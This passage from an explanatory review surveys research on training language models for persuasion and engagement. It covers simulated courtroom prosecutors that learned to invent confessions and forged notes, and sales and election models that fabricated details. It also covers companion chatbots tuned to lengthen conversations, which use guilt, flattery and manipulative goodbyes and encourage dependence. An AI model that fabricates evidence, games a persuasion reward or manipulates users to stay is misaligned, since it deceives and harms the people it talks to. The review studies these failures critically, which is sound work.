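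The second petition experiment had about 1,000 people per strategy. At a signing rate of 30%, that is enough to detect differences of about 6 points, so the experiment could distinguish the best strategy from the worst, but not the three best from one another.

Reinforcement learning does not need a statistically significant result at every step, because it can add up many weak signals. But those signals are still subject to the same noise, and training also has to identify which of several replies led to the signature. A developer could reuse recorded signatures by training a reward model on them, as the researchers did with opinions, but would first have to collect tens of thousands of conversations in which people could sign something real. Developers may therefore be tempted to use opinions instead. A cautious developer could train on opinions and then test the finished model on actions,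 which needs only one large comparison.

### Competing with professional persuaders

A model can persuade people very effectively without being trained on user outcomes. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared commercial models with several groups of people who tried to persuade others by typing. The researchers gave the models instructions on how to persuade but did not train them on opinion change or donations.

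In most groups of human persuaders, the best performers could win up to £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours on research. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The table shows the effects on opinion in percentage points.

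| Human persuaders | Their effect | The models' lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters for eight hours. The debaters could practise against the model, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's opinion, and read what the model would have written instead. Coaching did not significantly improve their results, and the models still led by 4.1 points.

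The models lost their lead and did exactly as well as the coached debaters when the researchers held them to human message length and speed. Without these limits, the models wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote about 54 and took a minute and a half. The limits also reduced the models' checkable claims from 37 per conversation to about 12. People were poor at noticing when these claims were wrong. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that the other side had lied or made things up. A reward based on users' opinions will therefore not penalise a model for false claims that users cannot spot.

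The final experiment measured donations to Save the Children, the charity in the PersuasionForGood conversations. Participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it after talking to a canvasser, Claude Opus 4.6, or a model that discussed a neutral topic. The canvassers earned £140 an hour in the experiment, and their firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity over seven years. Claude had instructions to explain what individual donations achieve, a strategy that had done well in the petition research.

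Compared with the neutral conversation, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and Claude raised them by 21.3 pence. The 14.7-pence difference has a 95% confidence interval of 11.3 to 18.1 pence. More people donated after talking to Claude, and those who donated gave more. This is much stronger evidence than the earlier tests of fundraising chatbots offer, because almost 2,900 people took part and the money was real.

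This experiment does not show that Claude would beat canvassers on a doorstep, because the canvassers had to type, could not paste in prepared text, and lost any advantage of being there in person. It is also less clear than in the debates why Claude succeeded. The researchers did not slow Claude down in this experiment, and their petition study suggests that the amount of information matters less for actions than for opinions.

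The experiments produced transcripts labelled with their persuasive effects, which someone could use to train a more persuasive model. Hackenburg and colleagues give this as one reason the UK AI Security Institute does not allow the researchers to share most of the transcripts with outsiders. Another is that the transcripts often contain personal data.

The researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026. Among those who answered, the models' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after their conversation, people from the fundraising experiment received another £1, and neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave. A reward calculated at the end of each conversation would have counted the original effects in full.

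## A simulated courtroom: rewarding belief change alone

Survey answers like those behind the political reward model are expensive to collect, and someone still has to check which of the model's claims were false. Both jobs are easier in a simulation. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Boyi Wei and three colleagues at Microsoft Research and Princeton University trained small language models to play the prosecutor in historical criminal trials. A second language model played the juror, and the reward was the rise in the juror's belief that the defendant was guilty.

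### A fixed list of evidence

The trials took place at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, between 1674 and 1913. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) turned the court's published proceedings into games by splitting each trial into items of evidence. Wei and colleagues used 1,121 of these games for training and 100 for testing. The prosecutor sees a short description of the case and all the evidence, while the juror sees only the description and whatever evidence the prosecutor chooses to present.

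A game has three rounds. In each one the prosecutor writes an argument of about 500 words, and the juror replies with its reasons and a probability of guilt between 0 and 1. A neutral juror starts at 0.5 and a stubborn one at 0.1. The reward is

reward = final belief − starting belief + 0.1 × format score

The format score only encourages a correctly laid-out answer. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same case.

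The reward formula does not depend on the truth. The prosecutor's instructions include a request to be honest, but ignoring it does not reduce the reward. The juror is warned in its instructions that the prosecutor may hold evidence back, but also told that the evidence it does reveal "is always true".

The fixed list makes inventions easy to count. A claim by the prosecutor is an invention if it mentions a person, object, document, date or number that appears in neither the list nor the case description. The language model that played the juror also did the counting, this time with access to the evidence. It was told to leave out inferences, exaggerations and doubtful cases, so the counts are probably too low.

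This auditor also looked for 42 persuasion strategies. Wei and colleagues class 31 of them as aligned, including logical appeals, expert endorsement and storytelling, and 11 as misaligned:

- **Distortive strategies** misstate the facts. They are false information (the inventions), misrepresentation of real evidence, false promises and rumours.
- **Coercive strategies** put pressure on the juror or bend the rules. They include threats, impersonating an authority, misstating the burden of proof, and "belief coercion", which means dictating what the juror should believe.

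This division leniently counts time pressure, appeals to guilt and fear, and exploiting confirmation bias as aligned, although El-Sayed and colleagues would probably call some of these tactics manipulation.

Doctoral students in computer science reviewed the auditor's verdicts on misaligned strategies in 30 games and agreed with 95% of them. None of those games came from models trained on belief change alone, which produced the most inventions.

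### What the models learned

The main experiments used two models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. After 100 training steps against the stubborn juror, the average rise in belief went from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger one. Inventions rose from about one per game to more than six.

A rise of 0.86 brings the stubborn juror's average belief to 0.96. Because no belief can exceed 1, at most 8% of the games could have ended with a belief below 0.5. The juror's final belief was therefore a very poor guide to how strong the real evidence was.

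Training against a more sceptical juror made the models invent things more often. They did so in 73% of games when trained against the neutral juror and in nearly all games when trained against the stubborn one.

One trial shows how this happens. George Ackerman and David Gutteridge were accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. In the first round the trained 4B model relied mostly on the real evidence, such as a constable's discovery of the clothes under a bed, and the juror's belief rose to 0.45. The juror explained that there was still no eyewitness to the theft and no confession. In the second round the model invented evidence to meet these objections. It produced a note in Gutteridge's handwriting that read "I took the clothes. Put them under the bed. Don't tell." It also produced surveillance video from a public house, although the trial was held no later than 1913, before such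 video existed.

The 8B model kept inventing evidence even when it had almost won. In the last round of a forgery trial, when the juror's belief had already reached 0.92, the model added a forensic examiner, bank records and a confession under oath. The reward keeps rising until the belief reaches 1, so further inventions could still increase it slightly.

The trained models also invented substantially more than before on tasks outside their training, when selling a house viewing or giving nutrition advice. The number of inventions by the 8B model more than doubled. A 14B model trained on the trials showed the same pattern as the two smaller models.

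### Why inventions earned a high reward

Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 games to find out which strategies the reward favoured. In some games, they instructed the model to use a single named strategy so that rare strategies would also appear. Because some defendants face stronger evidence than others, the researchers removed the average effects of the case, the model and the instructions before correlating each strategy with the juror's final belief. After this adjustment, a final belief of 0.4 in a case where the juror usually ends at 0.2 counts as a better result than 0.8 in a case where the juror usually ends at 0.7.

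Misrepresentation, belief coercion and false information were among the strategies most strongly associated with a high final belief, and their use also grew most during training. But logical appeals also did well, as did anchoring, which uses an early piece of information as a reference point. The reward therefore did not distinguish honest from dishonest success. Wei and colleagues suggest that training then favours whichever effective behaviour is easiest to discover. Inventing evidence has an advantage here, because it lets a prosecutor supply whatever a case lacks instead of using only the items on the list.

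These are still correlations. Arguments that contain inventions may also be more forceful in other ways, which the adjustment does not remove.

The KL penalty for drifting from the starting model had a weight β of 0.01, which was too weak to hold the habit back. In the formula for the best policy under this penalty, a habit that raises the final belief by 0.1 would have its odds multiplied by exp(0.1/0.01), or about 22,000. GRPO rescales rewards, so this is only a rough guide to the actual run.

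### Deception or failure to recognise an invention

Wei and colleagues call an invented claim deception if the model can recognise that the claim has no support but makes it anyway, and hallucination if the model can't recognise this. To separate the two, they collected 100 invented claims from each of the start, middle and end of training, and asked the models from all three stages whether each claim was a true fact about the case. They asked once outside the game and once during it, when a judge interrupted the prosecutor with a question that the prosecutor had to answer truthfully.

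Later inventions were easier for the models to recognise, so they had become more blatant. But on a fixed set of claims, later models recognised fewer inventions. The models also made more mistakes in the prosecutor's role than outside it.

Wei and colleagues conclude that the model sometimes fails to recognise its inventions as inventions, so not all of them are deliberate deception. The answers it gave in the prosecutor's role are weak evidence for this, because training it to insist on guilt may also have made it more likely to stand by its evidence under questioning. Its answers outside the role are more convincing. Deliberate and unrecognised inventions earn the same reward, but they seem to need different remedies, since a model that can't recognise its inventions might stop making them if it learned to recognise them.

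### Four remedies

Wei and colleagues tried four ways to remove the misconduct while keeping the persuasion: guidance in the prompt, clean demonstrations, penalties, and training in detecting fabrications. The table covers the first three with the stubborn juror, and every row includes guidance.

| Remedy | Fall in misaligned strategies, 4B / 8B | Gain in belief shift, 4B / 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance alone, before reinforcement learning | 6% / 14% | – |
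| Demonstrations by the model itself, before reinforcement learning | 19% / 27% | – |
| Demonstrations by GPT-5.4-mini, before reinforcement learning | 45% / 16% | – |
| Penalty, after 200 steps | 57% / 55% | 27% / 26% |
| GPT-5.4-mini demonstrations and penalty, after 200 steps | 72% / 61% | 31% / 49% |

**Guidance** defined all 42 strategies in the prompt and forbade the 11 misaligned ones. It helped a little at first, but the models returned to the forbidden strategies once training rewarded belief change, whether or not they followed the prompt. In one assault trial, a model listed in its written reasoning the strategies it would avoid, including false claims. It then cited an invented letter dated 1 November 1849, "just one week before the assault", though the assault had taken place on 3 November.

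**Clean demonstrations** were 614 games in which the auditor had found no misaligned strategy. The researchers trained the model to imitate them before reinforcement learning. This changes the policy's starting point but not the reward. In the earlier KL penalty example, a style grew from 1% of replies to 60%. If demonstrations had halved its starting share to 0.5%, it would still have grown to 43%. The courtroom models likewise drifted back to misaligned strategies, though those that had imitated GPT-5.4-mini stayed better behaved than the others at the same stage.

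**Penalties** change the reward itself:

reward = final belief − starting belief + 0.1 × format score − 0.3 × number of misaligned strategies used

The penalty worked much better than guidance or demonstrations alone, but it limited the gain in persuasion. Without it, training had raised the belief shift by 76% for the 4B model and 132% for the 8B model, far more than in any penalised version. Demonstrations were more useful when combined with the penalty, because they gave the model effective honest arguments to build on. Models trained with both reached a balance of persuasion and misconduct comparable to that of GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5, two much stronger models.

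In the trial over the sailor's clothes, a 4B model trained this way relied on the constable's testimony and the defendants' false denials. The juror's belief reached 0.35 after one round and 0.82 after two, so an honest case could still win.

Inventing evidence still raises the reward whenever it increases the juror's final belief by more than the penalty of 0.3. Suppose an honest argument would bring the juror's belief to 0.7 in one trial and 0.3 in another, and an invented confession would bring it to 0.95 in both. In the first trial, the invention adds only 0.25 to the belief, so the honest argument gets a higher reward. In the second, it adds 0.65, which more than offsets the penalty. Inventing evidence therefore raises the reward most where the real evidence is weakest. The penalty also applies only once per strategy per game, so six inventions incur the same penalty as one. Both features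 may help explain why the penalty reduced coercive strategies more than distortive ones.

The auditor that set the penalty also measured the improvement, so a model could have learned to avoid what the auditor detects without becoming more honest. The human check is somewhat reassuring, because two of the four models it covered were trained with the penalty.

**Training in detection** tested the idea that models invent evidence because they can't recognise inventions. Alongside the usual reward for belief change, the models learned to label claims as true or false. The examples included real evidence, paraphrased evidence, evidence with one detail altered, and the models' own inventions. The models became nearly perfect at spotting inventions, but with the reward still favouring inventions, they used about as many misaligned strategies as before. Models trained with penalties behaved better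 without becoming much better at detection. Failing to recognise inventions may still explain some of them.

### Penalising false beliefs

A penalty on strategies needs a list of strategies, and a model may find one that isn't on it. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, instead penalised the result of deception, which is a listener with false beliefs. In their main training task, which Wei and colleagues later borrowed for the house viewings, a seller knows the truth about five features of a house and tries to persuade a buyer to view it. A language model estimates what the buyer believes about each feature, and the measure is

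belief misalignment = (final distance from the truth − initial distance from the truth)/number of the seller's messages

The distance sums the errors over all features. Suppose the house has no garage, and over two messages the buyer's belief in a garage rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The measure is then (0.9 − 0.5)/2 = 0.2. It counts any misleading impression, even one created by literally true sentences, but not a lie that the buyer doesn't believe.

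Twenty people rated the deceptiveness of 60 dialogues from four tasks. The new measure correlated with their ratings at 0.79, compared with 0.58 to 0.74 for four other measures, including a count of false statements.

Reinforcement learning against this measure cut average misalignment to 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.49 for the ordinary instruction-tuned version of the same model. Abdulhai and colleagues report no significant sacrifice in task performance, but the average task reward fell by about a quarter, from 0.53 to 0.40. A simpler method, imitation of filtered dialogues, reduced misalignment only to 0.25 but kept the task reward at 0.52. Instructions to be truthful were unreliable here too. With such an instruction, one model's misalignment fell from 0.48 to 0.33, but another's rose from 0.67 to 0.75.

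This approach and the courtroom penalty both work because the developers know the facts in advance. A developer could list the features of a house or the specifications of a product, but not every fact that might come up in a political argument.

### Sales, elections and social media

False claims also became more common in most cases when models were trained to win over customers, voters or readers. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two 8B models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches for electronics, statements for election candidates and social media posts about news articles. Each model wrote two versions of a text, and GPT-4o-mini played 20 people with different biographies, who each chose one. The model then learned to imitate the version most of them chose. A second method, shown in the table, also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

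| Task and model | Share of contests won against the starting model | Texts with false or misleading claims, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

The models had instructions to stay truthful, but they still invented details, often small ones. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not give the material. Another gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 instead of 78.

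The abstract presents a more uniform pattern than these results support. For sales and elections, it pairs the gain from one model or training method with the harm from another. In the sales task, Qwen made misleading claims in about four more pitches out of 1,024 and gained almost no customers. Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate. Still, false claims rose in five of the six rows, although none of the audiences had asked for false claims.

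El and Zou also tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The service rejected their election data, but they write that it has no comparable restriction on sales or social media.

In one of their tests, real people preferred the trained Llama's product description in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, almost exactly the 55.9% the simulation predicted. But El and Zou point out that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrications, so training on human feedback might produce fewer of them.

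### How simulated listeners differ from people

A person's choice between two short texts is fairly easy to simulate. In a conversation, the simulated person's beliefs also have to respond to each message as a human's would. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, asked people for their opinion after every message from GPT-5 and compared the results with simulations. About half of the people barely changed their opinion. The others' opinions changed a lot early on, then gradually moved partway back.

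Language models simply told to play the listener did not behave like this. Another language model rated how human the conversations and opinion changes looked, from 0 to 100. Real people scored 80 and these simulated listeners about 64. A more structured simulation scored 81. It stores the listener's related beliefs in a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities, and updates them after each message. It uses a language model only to break down the arguments and write the replies.

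The most worrying difference appeared when the persuader only repeated that a statement was true or false. The plain simulated listeners changed their opinions more in response to this repetition than to GPT-5's arguments. On internet censorship, repetition moved one of them by 89 points out of 100, while GPT-5 moved it by less than one point. The listener with the Bayesian network responded less to repetition than to arguments. Among six persuaders, repetition ranked second with the plain listener and last with the one that had the Bayesian network.

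When Moore and colleagues compared simulated final beliefs with those of real people who had started from similar positions, the structured simulation had errors similar to those of the other simulations. But a policy trained on the plain listener could learn to repeat itself, and Moore and colleagues warn that an unfaithful simulator can favour the wrong strategies.

Another difficulty is that people differ in how they weigh evidence. Cheng and colleagues wrote such differences into their simulated jurors as equations. One of them, from the economist David Grether, is

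new odds = (old odds)^α × (strength of evidence)^β

The strength of evidence is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the defendant were guilty than if innocent. When α and β both equal 1, the juror follows Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities. If a juror starts with a 10% belief in guilt, which is odds of 1 to 9, and hears evidence of strength 9, Bayes' rule gives even odds, or 50%. A juror who underreacts to the evidence (β = 0.5) reaches only 25%, and one who partly neglects the starting odds (α = 0.5) reaches 75%.

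Large models could follow such equations when the prompt described them, but small ones were unreliable at it. Reinforcement learning reduced the small models' errors by 26.5% on average. Even models told to follow Bayes' rule convicted more often when the strongest evidence for guilt came first, although the rule gives the same result whatever the order of the evidence.

Cheng and colleagues then fitted the equation to real verdicts from 446 Old Bailey sessions. The stronger models matched the verdicts roughly 5% to 9% better with prompts based on the fitted values than with descriptions of a judge's persona. They also found that prosecutors trained against a mixture of jurors changed beliefs 2.5% to 12% more than prosecutors trained only against Bayesian jurors, even when the new juror was GPT-5-mini.

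Wei and colleagues used a narrower juror, with Bayes' rule in its instructions and only two possible starting beliefs. Their results held up with a juror from another developer, DeepSeek, but that juror was also a language model, so some of what the prosecutors learned may not work on people. Belief coercion often consists of announcing that the probability of guilt is now over 90%, which may have more influence on a language model that has to produce a number than on a person. An invented confession seems more likely to work on anyone who can't check it. In the political experiments with real people, accuracy also tended to fall as persuasion rose.

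### Rewarding each turn

The courtroom reward arrives only after the third round, so it does not show which argument changed the juror's mind. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called PROBE-RPO that rewards every turn. The simulated listener has a hidden reason for resisting, such as a threat to its identity or a dislike of pressure. After each of the listener's replies, software copies the conversation and, in the copy, asks the listener three yes-or-no questions: whether the persuader understands its worries, whether the persuader is persuasive, and whether the listener feels more open to the proposal. The software reads the probabilities of "yes" and "no" directly from the model and then discards the copy, so the questions can't affect the conversation.

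For each question, the score is the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no". The average of the three scores, *B*, lies between −1 and 1, and the reward for a turn is

turn reward = (*B* after the turn − *B* before it)/2

If *B* goes from −0.8 to −0.2 and then to 0.6, the two turns earn 0.3 and 0.4. The total, 0.7, is half the overall change in *B*, as it would be for any number of turns. Turn rewards help identify which messages worked, but they also change what the model is trained to do, because they favour ending with a high *B* whether or not the listener accepts the proposal. In the trial over the sailor's clothes, they would have given extra credit to the message that contained the forged note.

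Liu and colleagues combined these rewards with a reward for the final outcome, which ranged from +3 for full acceptance to −3 for rejection, and a language model's rating of the persuader's strategy. On 120 new scenarios, the trained 4B model won full acceptance in 52.5% of conversations. The rate was 35.8% for the same model trained without turn rewards and 25.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, the best of the untrained models. Most of the improvement came from conversations that would otherwise have ended without a decision.

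Part of the reason is that GRPO learns only from differences in reward between attempts at the same scenario. If all four attempts end in the same way, the final outcome provides no such difference, but turn rewards can still show which attempt came closest.

The weight on turn rewards had to be moderate. When Liu and colleagues doubled it, acceptance fell to 30.0%, although the listener's final beliefs were just as favourable. With turn rewards alone, acceptance was 19.2%. The model had learned to make the listener receptive without getting it to agree, so even a direct measure of the listener's attitude was only a proxy for its decision.

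The best model learned tactics that look fairly benign. It opened about 80% of conversations with questions about the listener's concerns and later moved on to specific plans and requests for a decision. But none of the three questions used to set the reward covers honesty or pressure, and all the listeners were language models. Liu and colleagues suggest also asking listeners whether they felt pressured, and lowering the reward if they did.

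A developer can't read hidden probabilities from a real person, so they would have to interrupt the conversation and ask what the person believes. Moore and colleagues did this after every message, but they caution that repeated questions can change how people respond.

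## Companion chatbots: rewarding long conversations and return visits

People talk to companion chatbots for company, comfort or entertainment, and the chatbot usually plays a friend, a partner or a fictional character. A company that runs such an app earns money when people keep using it, and its logs record whether they do, so it can train on that outcome without simulated listeners or surveys. Chai Research, which runs one of these apps, published an early account of this kind of training.

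### Chai's engagement reward

In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) started with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on novels because ordinary dialogue data had made it bland. They then added a reward for engagement in three steps.

1. They took records of conversations from the app, 50 million in all, each ending with a reply from the chatbot. In the best version, a reply got the label 1 if the user went on to send at least two more messages and did not press the button that asks for a different reply. Otherwise it got 0.
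2. They trained a small reward model, based on GPT-2, to predict this label from the last 256 tokens of the conversation.
3. In the live app, the chatbot wrote four replies to each message, and the user saw only the one with the highest predicted score.

The labels didn't require anyone to rate replies, but they are crude. The last two replies of every conversation get a 0, even if the user stopped for an unrelated reason, such as a bus arriving. Those errors average out over millions of conversations, but the labels are also consistently wrong about good replies that regularly come just before the end, such as wishing a tired user good night, which will nearly always get a 0.

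Irvine and colleagues ran short A/B tests of conversation length, measured as the number of messages a user sends per session. The reward model increased this number by up to 70%. To measure retention, they assigned new users to groups of at least 10,000 and counted how many were still using the app after 30 days. The table compares versions of the chatbot using three different reward models with the same chatbot without one.

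| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention at 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

According to the abstract, the 70% rise in length "translates to" the rise of more than 30% in retention, but the two figures come from different versions. The version with the best retention lengthened conversations by only 16.8%, while predicting whether users would continue gave the longest conversations and the smallest gain in retention. Conversation length was therefore a poor proxy for retention, even though both are measures of engagement. Perhaps people can keep talking for a while to a chatbot that annoys them, whereas asking for another reply is a fairly direct complaint.

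Training on ten times as many examples added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while using a reward model with ten times as many parameters added 5. An app with many users therefore has an advantage in training for engagement.

The paper has no results on whether users felt better or lonelier, slept less, saw less of their friends, or wished they had spent the time differently. It also doesn't analyse which kinds of reply the reward model scored highly, so it's unclear whether users stayed because the chatbot became wittier or because it became harder to leave.

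### Choosing the best of four

Like the reward model in the political experiments, Chai's changes which replies users read without changing the chatbot's parameters. Suppose someone writes that it is late and they should go to bed. The chatbot drafts four replies, and the reward model scores them (the numbers are invented):

| Draft | Predicted chance that the user continues |
|---|---|
| Sleep well! | 10% |
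| Sleep well, and good luck with the interview. | 15% |
| What time do you have to be up? | 45% |
| Wait, there's something I never told you. | 70% |

Suppose the chatbot writes four drafts and the user gets the one the reward model ranks highest. If 10% of the chatbot's drafts contain a hook to keep the user talking, and the reward model always ranks hooks first, the user will get a hook about 34% of the time (1 − 0.9⁴). Mild reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would produce the same increase if drafts with a hook earned one more unit of reward than all others and the penalty coefficient β were about 0.64.

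Hooks become more common if the developer trains the chatbot to imitate the selected replies and then selects again. They would make up 34% of replies after one round, 81% after two and over 99% after three. Drawing 16 drafts instead of four would also bring the share to 81% after one round, because two rounds of best-of-four are equivalent to one round of best-of-16.

### What Chai has disclosed since

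Chai now draws 16. Its chief executive, William Beauchamp, described the system in early 2025 in a Latent Space podcast interview, *Outlasting Noam Shazeer, crowdsourcing Chat + AI with >1.4m DAU*. He said a reward model can start by predicting whether the user will respond. He also said Chai had stopped waiting 30 days for retention tests. Instead, it shows each new model to about 5,000 users and uses their feedback to rank it within about three hours. The company evaluated 20 to 50 models a day this way.

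Beauchamp said he could make any language model 20% funnier by training it to swear, and that it is hard to tell such tricks from real improvements. He also said that early bots for news and recipes had attracted no users. The first success was a therapist bot, which about 20 people used for an average of 20 minutes. Some of the people most drawn to a companion app may therefore be looking for help, and a mistake in the reward could hurt them most.

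Chai Research has moved from selection to training the model itself. Its press release *CHAI AI the research lab has now trained a social LLM* lists GRPO and several preference-learning methods, and reports longer 30-day retention among the results. The company's *AI Post Training* announces sustained reinforcement learning on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model.

In 2023 a Belgian man died by suicide after weeks of conversation with a chatbot on Chai's app. One of the company's founders told Motherboard that it would be wrong to blame the makers of GPT-J, because "all the optimisation towards being more emotional, fun and engaging" was Chai's own work. Chai added a message about getting help, which appears when users discuss suicide. A single death can't show how much the training contributed, if at all, and the company's published tests were not designed to measure this.

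### Fifteen versions at Meta

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives a much fuller account of the same kind of work at Meta. The team developed 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create and share on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, with the stated goal of increasing engagement. They measured breadth, meaning how regularly people used the characters over a week, and depth, meaning how much people used them if they used them at all. Of the eight versions released to the public, seven increased engagement in week-long A/B tests, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

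The reward came mostly from trained annotators, who chose the more engaging of two replies. Nie and colleagues also trained models to predict whether a user would write again within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up. They used these predictions to help pick the best of several drafts as training examples, but judged the predictions too easy to exploit as a direct reward. For instance, a predictor could score well by recognising the type of conversation, such as romantic role-play, without judging the reply. Ratings are also biased towards flattery, which mattered at OpenAI in 2025.

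With version 12, depth of engagement still fell by 2.9% and breadth hardly changed, even though the reward model scored its replies higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons on conversations from real users. That preference rate was higher than for any successful version. Version 12 also used far more emojis. Nie and colleagues diagnosed over-optimisation and now treat a preference rate above 65% as a warning.

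That safeguard keeps a faulty reward model from reducing engagement, but it doesn't protect users from any harm that engagement itself causes. The team tracked safety, preachiness, needless refusals and instruction-following, but reported no measure of user wellbeing.

A company can also optimise for engagement without including it in any training reward. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users instead of helping them*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that releasing an update only when it improves retention resembles a step of reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 or 0. According to the post, this has probably not shaped models much so far. The comparison fits a team that tests dozens of versions a day better than one that tests three a month.

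### A month with a warmer or colder chatbot

To find out whether engagement tracks benefit, researchers have to measure both in the same people over a long enough period. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) did this in two randomised trials with 3,534 British adults, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. Most of the team worked at the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute or both. In the main trial, 2,028 people were asked to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions again a month later.

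The researchers varied how strongly the chatbot encouraged a relationship with the user. They found a pattern in the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B that corresponds to joking, professing feelings, sharing confidences and showing interest in the user. Adding this pattern, called a steering vector, made the model warmer, and subtracting it made the model colder and more formal. They set the strength with a multiplier from −1 to +1. The table shows the difference between the warm and cold versions in the four-week trial, on scales from 0 to 100.

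| Measure | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was, first conversation | +11 |
| How engaging it was, twentieth conversation | +4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

Kirk and colleagues interpret these results using the distinction addiction research makes between liking something and wanting it. Over the month, people liked the warm versions less and the cold ones more. Yet the warm versions left people sadder to stop than the cold ones did, and this difference also grew. People felt less understood by the chatbot over time, especially by the warm versions, unlike in a deepening friendship.

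Right after a conversation, the warm versions improved people's mood by 2.5 points more than the cold ones, but this advantage shrank too. After four weeks the difference in emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05. The difference in social health, which covers loneliness and contact with others, was 0.04 and not significant. The trial was large enough to rule out all but very small benefits of warmth.

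People told to discuss personal and emotional matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than people told to discuss politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. The emotional conversations may not have done harm, because people who had them ended up about as well as those who had talked to a chatbot only once. The political conversations seem to have helped a little, although the researchers didn't randomise people between the two trials.

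A developer who collected ratings after one conversation would overestimate how much people will like a warm chatbot a month later. A reward based on users' desire to return would favour warmth for the whole month. Neither measure would show that warmth did not improve wellbeing. Attachment was strongest at a moderate dose of warmth (0.5) and weaker at the highest dose, so an optimiser might not produce an extremely affectionate chatbot. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was already at about 0.28.

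The trial has limits as evidence about companion apps. Participants talked on a schedule, so their return visits are a poor guide to whether they would have come back by choice. They were also a cross-section of adults rather than people who had sought out a companion, some of whom talk to one for hours a day. The researchers set the chatbot's warmth by hand, so they tested a trait that a reward for engagement might select, but did not train a model on such a reward.

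### When the user says goodbye

A chatbot rewarded for engagement can increase its reward most when a user is about to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas and colleagues (2025) studied how six companion apps respond to goodbyes. A GPT model played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion, and then wrote something like "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies from each app and sorted the manipulative ones by tactic. Some companions hinted at a benefit to staying, which plays on the fear of missing out. Others implied that the user was hurting them by leaving, pressed the user with questions, or carried on as if nobody had said goodbye.

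In follow-up experiments with people, such farewells increased users' activity after saying goodbye by up to 14 times. Curiosity and anger explained the effect, not enjoyment. Under Chai's labelling rule, a user's angry reply followed by one more message would have counted as a success.

This evidence shows how the apps behave but doesn't establish why. Training on engagement could have produced the tactics, but they could also come from the underlying models' training data, which includes a great deal of romantic fiction in which lovers plead with each other to stay, or from the written descriptions of the characters that several of the apps use. To show that engagement training was responsible, researchers would have to compare farewells from the same model, playing the same character, before and after that training.

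Instructions alone can change how much a model manipulates. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in 1,000 scenarios, such as comforting someone upset or advising on a purchase. In each one, a hidden instruction set the model's main objective, and GPT-4o played a user with particular weaknesses for four turns. Another copy of GPT-4o then used the conversation and the model's private reasoning to score 15 manipulative strategies from 0 to 10.

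The four models that averaged more than 30 points out of 150 were Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2. GPT-5.4 scored lower despite being about as capable, so capable models don't have to be manipulative. No model denied facts outright. Flattering feedback was among the most common strategies, and models encouraged dependence most often when the user wanted emotional support. Where models encouraged dependence more, the simulated users resisted less (a correlation of −0.73 across averages for each model and type of scenario).

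Yue and colleagues then gave DeepSeek-V3.2 different objectives, including prolonging the dialogue and making the user more dependent. Its tactics changed markedly with both harmful and benign instructions. A company could therefore make a chatbot try to keep users from leaving when they say goodbye with one sentence in a prompt, and might reduce this behaviour the same way. But the courtroom experiments suggest that a prompt no longer prevents a behaviour once training rewards it. CogManip uses one model as both the user and the judge, so its scores are better for comparing chatbots than for estimating how many people they would affect.

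### When a return visit is a good sign

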